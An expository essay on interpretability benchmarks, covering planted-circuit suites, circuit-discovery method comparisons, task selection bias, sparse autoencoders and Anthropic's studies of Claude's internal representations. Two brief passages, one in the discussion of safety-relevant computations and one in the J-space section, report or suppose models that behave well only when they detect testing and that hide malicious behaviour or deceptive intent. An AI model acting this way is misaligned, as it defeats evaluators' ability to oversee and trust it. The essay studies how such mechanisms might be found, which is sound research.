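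INTERPBENCH's cases 40 to 78 correspond to the first 39 programs in TracrBench's list, in the same order, but nine of these cases have no model. Their programs return the first or second element (two programs), sort the list, rank its elements, count how often elements occur (three programs), add each element's index to it, or set the elements at even positions to zero. None of the nine is pointwise. Gupta and colleagues apparently included these programs in the suite's numbering but never released models for them.

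Training is the most likely reason, because SIIT models have to match the algorithm almost perfectly. Gupta and colleagues required 100% accuracy under swaps for the 16 main models and aimed for 99.9% with the later ones.

The released models suggest that high interchange intervention accuracy is harder to reach on attention tasks. Among the 69 later models, 36 of the 43 pointwise ones have an accuracy of 100%, compared with 7 of the 22 that need attention. Several of those 22 only just reach 99.9%. If only successful models were released, models for other attention tasks may well have fallen short.

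Gupta and colleagues also report trying different loss weights and training for up to 3,000 epochs. In an experiment on seven tasks, results were almost the same across random seeds for some tasks but varied a lot for others. The settings files for the later models list several seeds and strictness weights, as one would expect if the team had to make repeated attempts.

Some of the gaps could have other explanations. The three programs that count how often elements occur and TracrBench's identity program each overlap with a task that Gupta and colleagues already had. Some compiled models may also have been too large to train conveniently. Difficulty can't explain every gap, since INTERPBENCH includes a model that returns the last element but not one that returns the first.

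If failed training did remove most of the missing tasks, the training requirement that makes the answer key trustworthy would make the suite easier, as well as reducing the number of tasks that need attention. An algorithm passes the swap test most easily if each of its steps fits into a component that can be swapped by itself. Computations that spread a step over many components are harder to install this way, and also harder for interpretability methods to analyse.

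### The planted IOI circuit and GPT-2's

INTERPBENCH's IOI model looks like an exception, since it works on English sentences and its circuit comes from a real language model. The planted algorithm has three steps. In the "Mary" and "John" sentence, a duplicate-token step finds the earlier position of the repeated name, "John". An inhibition step then copies the name from that position, and a name-mover step raises the logits of all names except the copied one, so the model answers "Mary".

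The original circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some lower the score of the correct name, and others take over when researchers remove the main name movers. The planted version has neither kind of head.

Each planted step also corresponds to a whole layer. The model has six layers with four heads each, and a step may use all the heads in its layer. The answer key therefore can't show whether a method picked the right head within a layer, and much of the GPT-2 explanation is about that choice of heads.

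Gupta and colleagues measured how often swapping a single component changed each model's answer. The GPT-2 figures leave out the model's first MLP, which the published explanation doesn't cover.

| | Component in the circuit | Component outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted IOI model | 99% (median), never below 48% | At most 0.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 2.8% (average) | 0.9% (average) |

In the planted model, a method could sort the components correctly by testing them one at a time and setting a threshold almost anywhere between 1% and 48%. No threshold works in GPT-2, because the two groups overlap. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 spreads the computation more widely or has more redundancy. The published circuit could also be partly wrong, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

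The two models complete the same kind of sentence, but finding the circuit is a very different problem in each. In GPT-2, a method has to deal with components that back each other up or work against each other. In the planted model, it only has to follow a chain of three necessary steps. Success there is weak evidence that a method can handle GPT-2, although failure would show a serious weakness.

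The planted model also does much less than GPT-2, which predicts the next word in any kind of text and whose components have other functions. Gupta and colleagues also trained their model to predict the rest of the sentence, but they weighted the losses that install the circuit ten times as heavily. They acknowledge that each of their models has only one algorithmic circuit, whereas a language model performs many subtasks.

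### Randomly generated programs

When programs are generated randomly, nobody has to think of tasks. Thurnherr and Riesen, and separately Langosco and colleagues, generated large numbers of RASP programs by combining a few basic operations. They compiled these programs into transformers and used them to train decompilers, which are networks that try to recover a transformer's program from its weights. Training a decompiler takes far more examples than anyone could write by hand.

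Thurnherr and Scheurer object that randomly generated programs often produce models that are hard to decipher and don't correspond to realistic algorithms. Being hard to decipher isn't necessarily a fault in a test model, since GPT-2 is hard to decipher too. The lack of realism matters more, because a random generator also produces some tasks more often than others. Its designer decides which operations the programs can use, how often each appears and how long the programs are.

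A random program can also contain steps that have no effect on the output. For example, a generator might write a program that counts the a's so far and then tests whether the count is at least zero, which is always true. The compiled model has an attention head that does the counting, so the answer key includes it, but no swap of that head can change the output. A method that reasonably leaves the head out would lose points.

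Programs chosen by people can have the same problem. In INTERPBENCH's identity task, which returns the input unchanged, Gupta and colleagues found that swapping at least one component of the official circuit had no effect on the output.

A designer can filter out programs whose output never changes and require that a certain share of the rest use attention. This would correct the shortage of attention tasks in INTERPBENCH fairly easily, at least for compiled models. Retraining the same programs with SIIT could bring the shortage back if the attention tasks again fail to train. The limits of RASP and Tracr still apply to every generated program, however many there are.

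## What a suite score says about untested computations

A suite's average score depends on which tasks are in it, and researchers usually care about a different set, such as the computations of a language model. Suppose this target population consists of several types of task. Type $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the target, and a method's average score on that type is $s_k$. The method's target score is then

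$$T = \sum_k p_k s_k.$$

In the suite, type $k$ makes up a share $q_k$, so the suite's average is $S = \sum_k q_k s_k$. Task selection bias is the difference between the two:

$$S - T = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,s_k.$$

The bias is zero if the suite has the same share of each type of computation as the target, or if the method does equally well on every type. A lopsided suite biases a comparison of two methods only if the gap between them varies across types.

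Here is an invented example. Method A scores 0.98 on pointwise tasks and 0.70 on all others, while method B scores 0.90 and 0.78.

| Share of pointwise tasks | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.728 | 0.792 |
| 50% | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 54% | 0.851 | 0.845 |
| 61% | 0.871 | 0.853 |

Half of INTERPBENCH's 16 main tasks are pointwise, as are 61% of its full set of 84. A and B would therefore tie on the main tasks and A would lead on the full set, even though B is clearly better for a target that is only 10% pointwise.

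### What reweighting can fix

If a paper reports scores for each type separately, readers can recompute the average using the shares they think each type has in the target. Choosing those shares is hard because it means deciding whether to weight a computation by how often a model uses it or by how much depends on it, but the choice is then at least visible.

Reweighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few tasks, since only seven of INTERPBENCH's main tasks need attention. If scores on such tasks typically vary by 0.15 around their average, the average of seven has a standard error of about 0.06, nearly as large as the 0.08 gap between A and B. Reweighting also assumes that the seven represent tasks that need attention in general, which is doubtful when sorting is missing.

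Reweighting can't help with types that the suite doesn't contain, because there is no score to put a weight on. Suppose 60% of the target is absent from the suite, and a method recovers the correct circuit in 90% of the cases that are present. If it always fails on the absent types, its target rate is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If it always succeeds on them, the rate is 0.36 + 0.6 = 0.96. More generally, for an absent share $u$ and a measured rate $r$,

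$$(1-u)\,r \;\le\; T \;\le\; (1-u)\,r + u.$$

The width of this range is $u$ regardless of how many tasks the suite has, so adding another 50 pointwise tasks would make $r$ more precise without narrowing the range.

Comparisons between methods are affected even more. If 60% of the target is absent from the suite, and method A recovers every circuit in the suite while method B recovers none, A's rate on the target could still be as low as 0.40 and B's as high as 0.60. Once more than half of the target is absent, no lead on the suite can guarantee a lead on the target.

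Nobody expects results that extreme, but ruling them out requires an assumption about how scores on the absent types relate to scores on the measured ones, and that assumption has to come from outside the suite. One possible assumption is that planted circuits are easier than everything else, so a method does no better on the absent types than on the measured ones. This is roughly what people mean when they call a suite a minimum bar. It lowers the top of the range in the first example from 0.96 to 0.90 and leaves the bottom at 0.36.

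### Five methods on sixteen tasks

Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-discovery methods on INTERPBENCH's main tasks. All five treat the model as a graph whose edges are connections between components, and search for the edges that belong to the circuit.

- ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backwards from the output. It removes one edge at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set threshold.
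- Subnetwork Probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off without hurting performance.
- Edgewise SP does the same for edges.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once, without removing any.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradients over several steps, which usually makes the estimate more accurate.

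The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-circuit edge. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Chance that ACDC has the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| SP | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Edgewise SP | 0.028 | 54% |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 91% |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 56% |

The last column gives the chance that a random ACDC score beats a random score of the other method, counting ties as half. In this column 54% is significant and 56% is not, probably because the test compares two methods task by task and can detect a small lead if it is consistent. Gupta and colleagues name a test for unpaired scores, but their p-values fit a paired one. With 16 tasks, the smallest two-sided p-value such a test can give is 2/2¹⁶, or 0.000031, which is what they report for edgewise SP against EAP.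 ACDC is therefore probably slightly better than edgewise SP on most tasks. That lead would not be significant under a strict correction for ten comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, but the leads over SP and EAP would be.

An earlier evaluation, mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, found ACDC and SP about equally good. Having an answer key therefore helped INTERPBENCH reveal a clear difference between them, though part of that difference may come from the scoring. SP selects components, and Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as selected whenever SP had selected the components at both ends. This adds false edges if two components belong to the circuit but don't feed into each other.

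They also conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks because the difference isn't significant. But 16 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

All these p-values apply only to further tasks chosen in the same way. A p-value of 0.0004 is strong evidence that ACDC would beat SP on another 16 short symbolic programs. But none of the 16 tested tasks requires weighing evidence, so the result is not evidence about how the methods would compare on tasks that do.

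A newer result suggests that the suite may also not distinguish well between good methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares EAP-IG with CircuitLasso by counting missing and extra edges. The two methods have identical results on 11 of the 16 tasks and differ by at most one edge on the other five. About three quarters of EAP-IG's errors, and an even larger share of CircuitLasso's, are missing edges. The paper concludes that CircuitLasso matches EAP-IG while using fewer computational resources, which is fair for these tasks, but any ranking of the two by accuracy would depend on only five tasks.

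### Do the rankings hold on natural models?

In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) scored many of the same kinds of methods on language models without planted circuits: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are the "Mary" and "John" task (IOI), addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and grade-school science questions from the ARC test. They also trained one model with a planted IOI circuit, following INTERPBENCH.

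Natural models have no answer key, so the score has to come from the model's behaviour. Let $m$ be how strongly a model prefers the right answer to the answer for an altered prompt. For a circuit $C$ in a full model $N$, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced by its activation on the altered prompt. The circuit reproduces the full model's preference if $f = 1$ and none of it if $f = 0$. Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ for circuits of many sizes and derive two scores. CPR is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without the components that work against the right answer may prefer it more strongly than the full model does. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

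The planted model has an AUROC instead. These are some of the results for IOI:

| Method | Planted model, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
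| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact edge patching swaps one edge at a time and measures the true effect, which EAP only estimates. Exact patching has the best score on GPT-2 and the worst on the planted model, where reversing its ranking would raise its AUROC to 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, or because the effects of single edges don't predict the effect of removing many together.

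Ten methods have scores on all three models, which is enough for a rough rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The figures below use the published, rounded scores.

| Models compared | All ten methods | Without exact edge patching |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and GPT-2 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Planted and Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

If we exclude exact edge patching as a special case, the methods' scores on the two natural models agree much better with each other than either set does with the scores on the planted model. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, since several of the ten methods are variants of each other. There is also only one planted model, and random guessing scored 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences there may be noise.

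The ranking of EAP-IG above EAP is easier to check, because *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists CPR and CMD scores for both methods on 11 combinations of natural model and task. The inputs version of EAP-IG has a better CPR than EAP in all 11. Its CMD is better in four, worse in three and tied in four. So INTERPBENCH's ranking holds up well on CPR but hardly at all on CMD.

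The shared task, a public competition on MIB, might have shown whether newer methods do equally well on planted and natural models. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, but the published results give no planted-model score for any of them. Results don't always carry over from one natural model to another. A method that traces whole paths through the network had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, which isn't far from random. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and say the best method seems to depend on the measure.

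### Task, training or measure?

Task selection bias can't explain the disagreement over IOI, because the task is the same in every column. The models and the measures differ. Write $s_k^{\text{pl}}$ for a method's score on type $k$ in planted models and $s_k^{\text{nat}}$ for its score in natural ones. The gap between a suite's average and the score that researchers want then has two parts:

$$\sum_k q_k s_k^{\text{pl}} - \sum_k p_k s_k^{\text{nat}} = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,s_k^{\text{pl}} + \sum_k p_k\left(s_k^{\text{pl}} - s_k^{\text{nat}}\right).$$

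The first sum is task selection bias. The second comes from how the models were made and would remain even if the suite had the right mix of tasks.

The clearest evidence for a task effect comes from a natural model. Llama-3.1 has scores on all of MIB's main tasks, so the model and the measure stay fixed while the task changes. These are the CPR scores of EAP and the activations version of EAP-IG:

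| Task on Llama-3.1 | EAP | EAP-IG, activations version |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| ARC, easy questions | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ARC, hard questions | 0.82 | 0.63 |

EAP-IG is far ahead on IOI and arithmetic, the two tasks that interpretability researchers have studied most, and behind on the other three. A benchmark with only IOI and arithmetic would have led researchers to choose the wrong method for the others. The CMD results are similar, with EAP ahead on the same three tasks. Stored knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference, because the answers to the colour questions are in the prompt. The multiple-choice format or the longer prompts could be responsible.

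The same circuit tends to be harder to find in trained weights than in compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on two models for each main task, one compiled and one trained with SIIT, that run the same program with different weights. ACDC's edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled model for all but five tasks.

InterpBench also trained ordinary models on some of its tasks, without planting circuits. These models have no known correct circuit, so InterpBench removed the components that ACDC rejected at different thresholds and measured how much accuracy was left. Averaged over five tasks, the results for ordinary models correlated at 0.80 with those for SIIT models and at 0.57 with those for compiled models. SIIT models are therefore more realistic test subjects than compiled models, at least for ACDC. But the experiment used only one method, so it doesn't show that several methods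 would rank in the same order on SIIT models as on ordinary ones.

Gupta and colleagues found that SIIT models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models matched the algorithm perfectly. This could affect the ranking of methods. EAP and SP, which depend on gradients, did worse than ACDC, which doesn't.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to its only rival by a logit difference of 10, which gives it a probability of 99.995%. Swapping an important edge would change the difference to −10 and reduce the probability to almost 0. But at a difference of 10, the probability barely changes with the logit difference, and the slope is about 0.000045. Multiplying this slope by the change of −20 gives an estimated effect of −0.0009, while the true effect is almost −1. Averaging the slope at five points along the way (8,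 4, 0, −4 and −8) gives an estimate of about −1.14. EAP-IG averages slopes in this way, and it did nearly as well as ACDC.

But small gradients can only be part of the explanation. If they shrank every edge's estimate by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same, so some edges must be affected more than others. The problem also doesn't seem to occur in every planted model, since EAP scored 0.73 and the inputs version of EAP-IG scored 0.71 on MIB's planted IOI model.

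The measures used on natural models also have problems. CMD, as defined, gives 80% of its weight to circuits that contain more than a fifth of all edges, so it can hardly distinguish two methods that disagree only about the few most important edges. It also favours methods that search for circuits using the same kind of activation replacement as the scoring. This may be why replacing activations with averages makes EAP score much worse on GPT-2 but slightly better on the planted model.

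*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that, on INTERPBENCH tasks, faithfulness scores were sometimes higher for the worse of two circuits, even when the same method had found both and they were the same size. This would have been hard to discover without planted circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports behavioural recovery and component overlap separately because the two may not agree. When a planted model and a natural model rank methods differently, the natural model's score may therefore be the wrong one.

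### Is a suite a minimum bar?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't find accurate circuits in INTERPBENCH won't give faithful results on the largest language models. They call this a worst-case analysis, though the argument assumes the suite is an easy case. Lindner and colleagues similarly recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

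On this view, failing is much more informative than passing. Suppose half of all new methods work on language models. Of those that work, 5% fail the suite, and of those that don't, 60% fail it. A method that fails then has an 8% chance of working, and a method that passes has a 70% chance. But suppose peculiarities of planted models make 40% of the working methods fail. The chances are then 40% for a method that fails and 60% for one that passes, so neither result changes the initial 50% estimate much. The argument depends on working methods rarely failing, which requires at least four things to be true.

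The planted circuit has to be easier to find than a circuit in a language model. This is very plausible for most of INTERPBENCH, because its models are small and swaps clearly separate the circuit from everything else. Lindner and colleagues expect compiled models to be easier to interpret than real models and to fit existing ideas about transformers better, and they warn that a tool could exploit this. Although this makes passing a weaker reason to trust a method, it supports the claim that a method should pass.

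The method's failure must also come from lacking an ability it would need on a language model. EAP's poor results on INTERPBENCH may not meet this condition. If they come from saturated gradients, the weakness is real but matters only in models with equally flat gradients. On GPT-2, EAP's CMD for IOI was within 0.01 of the best.

The test has to be fair to the method. Exact edge patching did worse than guessing on MIB's planted model, so it would have failed a minimum bar based on that model. Yet on GPT-2 it had the best CMD of all the methods that Mueller and colleagues tried, and its CPR was 2.30, compared with 1.85 for the inputs version of EAP-IG. Taken at face value, this is a counterexample to the minimum-bar argument, though a weak one because there were few examples. It does show that a single failure isn't enough to dismiss a method.

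Finally, the planted model has to contain whatever the method needs to work. Lindner and colleagues point out that some methods might rely on properties that real models have and compiled models lack. This is hardly a concern for ACDC, because it needs edges whose removal changes the output, and a planted circuit is built to have them. If ACDC had failed on most of INTERPBENCH, that would have been a good reason to distrust it on GPT-2.

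### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the obvious exception to this last premise. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large collection. It is designed for models whose activations hold many more features than dimensions, with only a few features active at a time. A model that only tracks the fraction of x's has hardly any features to separate, so an SAE could fail there and still work well on a language model.

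Gupta and colleagues leave SAEs out of their evaluation for this reason, so they in effect accept that their minimum bar doesn't apply to every method.

Passing can be just as uninformative. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) tests an SAE-based method on four Tracr models, which reverse a list, compute `frac_prevs`, sort a list, and sort a list by how often each token occurs. The method scored an AUROC of 1.0 on all four. But in the answer key, part of an attention head belonged to the circuit if it wrote anything non-trivial to the residual stream. Idle heads in a compiled model write nothing, so checking which outputs are always zero should also score 1.0, without an SAE.

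MIB has a harder test on natural models, which measures whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Mueller and colleagues trained one mask to select the relevant SAE features and another to select the relevant dimensions of the untransformed activations. They then swapped the selected parts between two inputs and checked whether the output changed as predicted. Averaged across layers, SAE features did worse than plain dimensions in all 16 comparisons, by 1 to 14 percentage points. In Gemma-2, for example, swaps targeting the answer's position in the colour questions worked 51% of the time with SAE features and 63% with plain dimensions.

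This is compatible with the perfect scores on Tracr models, because finding active heads and finding variables are different tasks, and the SAEs were different too. It also doesn't settle whether SAEs are useful. The masks learned from examples of a variable the researchers had already specified, whereas people mostly use SAEs to look for variables nobody has thought of yet. Arad and colleagues reuse the same SAE results as a baseline, and no team entered a new SAE method, so the competition didn't independently check those results.

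## Whether frontier models' important computations are left out

The gaps in the suites would matter less if the missing computations were unimportant. The claim that they are important, and that suite scores mislead as a result, has three premises:

1. The suites consist mainly of short symbolic programs.
2. The computations that matter most in frontier models, the most capable language models of their time, are mostly of other kinds.
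3. Interpretability methods perform differently on those other kinds.

The task count supports the premise about the suites. The premises about frontier models and about methods are harder to establish, but the argument depends on both. A lopsided suite is misleading only if methods' scores vary with the kind of computation.

### Three meanings of "matter most"

A computation can matter because it improves a model's predictions of ordinary text, because the model needs it for difficult tasks, or because it affects whether the model is safe. It can matter for one of these reasons but not the others.

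Suppose a model has two mechanisms, A and B. A acts on one token in a hundred, where it raises the right token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9. B acts on every token and multiplies the right token's probability by 1.05. Training reduces the average of $-\ln p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right token. Removing A increases this average loss by 0.01 × ln 9 = 0.022, while removing B increases it by ln 1.05 = 0.049. By this measure, B is more than twice as important as A.

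When a problem's solution depends on ten tokens of the kind that A handles, and errors are independent, the full model gets all ten right with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Removing B lowers this to 21%, and removing A lowers it to one in ten billion.

A computation might also be important for safety even if it contributes almost nothing to prediction or problem-solving. For example, if a model behaves well only when it recognises that somebody is testing it, the mechanism that recognises tests would be among those safety researchers would most want to find.

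### Tracing single answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, produces particular answers. They first replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million trained features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. For each prompt, they then drew an attribution graph of how the features influence each other and the output. The replacement isn't exact, so the graph also has error nodes for what the features fail to reproduce. Finally, they suppressed or activated features in the original model to check whether the effects matched the graph's predictions.

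Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas, and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features for California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model uses a shortcut alongside these two steps.

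In outline, this mechanism is a short program that looks up a state and then its capital, which RASP could express with two lookup tables. But the tables are stored facts, and the shortcut also supports the same answer, much like the overlapping mechanisms in factual recall. So whether the computation counts as symbolic depends partly on the level of detail at which it is described.

The same is true of rhyming. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before it wrote the second line. Changing the planned word there changed the word at the end of the line, while the same intervention at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. A program could store a target and use it later, but choosing words that lead naturally to "rabbit" is much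 harder to write as a rule.

The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even the successful cases cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also don't explain how the model computes its attention patterns, which correspond to selectors in RASP. For example, a graph can show that information about Texas influences the answer, but not why an attention head read from the position that held it.

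Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools. The cases show that some program-like mechanisms exist in a production model, but they can't be used to estimate how common such mechanisms are. The prompts without a satisfying explanation might involve more diffuse computations, or the replacement features might have missed the relevant concepts.

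### Concepts the model doesn't write down

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) measured how much a model depends on its internal representations of active concepts that it could put into words, whether or not it does so. The Anthropic researchers worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would change the stream at the final layer. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the lens for that layer is the average

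$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

over positions $t$, the same or later positions $t'$, and 1,000 prompts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's map from the final stream to the logits gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later, on average across many contexts.

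Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a typical position. The J-space is the part of the activations that such a small set can reproduce. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

Although the J-space is small, it has a large effect on answers that need an unstated intermediate step. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, and the "spider" direction is active even though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions changes the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

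The researchers then suppressed the J-space more generally by removing activity along the ten most active directions, except those for words the model was about to write. They did this at every position and across a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. In ordinary text, the same treatment changed the next-token prediction much less at most positions.

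As with mechanism A in the invented example, a component that contributes little to most predictions can be essential for some capabilities. A suite designer would give the J-space little attention if they chose tasks by their share of predictive performance, but would put it near the top if they chose tasks by their contribution to multi-step reasoning.

But the experiment doesn't separate symbolic computations from statistical ones. Of the fourteen tasks, heavy suppression hardly affected answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment or finding the odd one out. It lowered performance well below Haiku 4.5's on decoding a Caesar cipher, which has a short exact algorithm, but also on summarising texts and writing sonnets, which have no such algorithm. A J-space concept such as "spider" can serve as a variable in a program, but identifying the concept doesn't show how the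 model computed it or how later layers use it.

A model can also represent one quantity in both forms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the J-space, and changing J-space numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. The curved character count described earlier in a different Claude model suggests how a model might handle line breaks without such symbols. A suite that included only the stated count would therefore test a different computation from one that included only the line breaks, even though both tasks use the same information.

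The evidence on safety is more suggestive than systematic. The researchers found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space when the model was undergoing an alignment evaluation, and removing these representations sometimes exposed hidden malicious behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick". None of the planted tasks requires inferring from a long context that a situation is artificial, though a very simple rule could determine what a model does after making that inference. The lens is best at finding concepts that correspond to single tokens, so these examples may overrepresent the parts of the mechanism that are easy to put into words.

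### Symbolic mechanisms in language models

Other evidence points towards symbolic computation. Language models can learn a template from one example and fill it with new material. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which a model is given a passive sentence followed by a logical form, such as "translated (a compiler, the program)", and must turn a new sentence about a dog chasing a cat into the same form. This requires variable binding, which means keeping track of which phrase fills which role when the phrases change places. The template also works with random strings, where knowledge of English can't help.

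Smolensky and colleagues wrote a symbolic program for such tasks and compiled it into a modified transformer with discrete attention. This shows one way a network could do them. They explicitly leave open how trained language models do it, so their compiled model isn't evidence that Claude or any other language model contains the same program.

The J-space swaps are better evidence about trained models. If a representation works like a variable, replacing its value should affect every operation that uses it. When the Anthropic researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model answered questions about the capital, language and continent with the answers for China. They repeated this with 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words. The swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly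 for number words. So some concepts behave like variables much of the time, but SIIT requires swaps to work almost perfectly.

Another experiment tested whether these variables are discrete. The researchers replaced a country's name with a weighted mixture of two countries' input vectors, gradually varying the weights. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. The mixture is artificial, but the experiment shows that the model can turn a graded input into something close to a category.

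Another symbolic mechanism is the induction head, which copies from repeated passages. Induction heads appear in real language models and in small transformers trained on copying tasks, where researchers can recover the whole program.

### Rewriting a trained transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues reverse what Tracr does. They start with a transformer that learned its task by ordinary training, rewrite it as a program, and delete as much of the program as they can. Their language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), uses softmax attention, so its selectors can give positions different weights instead of only selecting or excluding them.

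The rewriting gives every path through the network its own variable. In a model with one layer and one head, the residual stream starts as the sum of a token part and a position part. Queries and keys can each depend on either part, so the head's attention scores are the sum of four selectors, one for each combination. The head then averages the tokens and the positions separately, which gives two new variables, and the MLP adds a third. Each of the five variables contributes separately to the logits, and the complete program has 13 lines.

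The number of lines in the program grows quickly with depth because every head needs a selector for each pair of existing variables. With four heads per layer and each MLP split into functions of one variable, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. A one-layer model of this kind becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

Layer normalisation complicates the translation because it rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the input. Huang and colleagues replace that amount with a fixed scale, trained to preserve the model's outputs. The translation is exact only if the replacement leaves those outputs unchanged.

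They then prune the program with trainable gates that switch off connections between variables. The training objective penalises the number of remaining connections and any change in the output. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they prune whole groups first and expand only what is left. Where possible, they replace the learned matrices with simple rules from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query". If no rule fits, a person has to interpret the operation from its inputs and outputs.

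A program succeeds if, on at least 90% of inputs, it makes the same predictions as the model at every position that counted in training. This test is strict for long outputs, but it still allows the program to differ from the model on up to one input in ten.

### Which programs came out

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and the test inputs had up to 150. For each task, the table gives the result for the model that did best on longer inputs.

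| | Accurate on longer inputs, program recovered | Accurate on longer inputs, no program | Inaccurate on longer inputs, no program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The eight algorithmic successes were finding the most frequent token, two versions of finding the more frequent bit, sorting, counting from one number to another, and three kinds of copying. The failures were parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated tokens. The addition model solved only half the problems even at the lengths it had trained on, so it had no complete algorithm to recover.

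Many of the recovered programs are very short. On the task of finding the most frequent token, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrank to the same three lines, which average all the tokens so far and output the one with the largest share.

The program for copying without repeats is an induction head. Suppose the input is 7, 2, 5 and the model has just copied the 7. The first attention step stores the previous token at every position, so the position of the 2 stores a 7. The second step finds the position whose stored token matches the current 7 and outputs the token there, which is 2.

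Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. It averages the tokens so far, including the beginning-of-sequence token, and applies thresholds to the shares:

| Tokens so far | Share of the special token | Share of "a" | Share of "b" | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | a or b |
| a, a, b, b | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | a or the end |
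| a, a, a, a | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | b |

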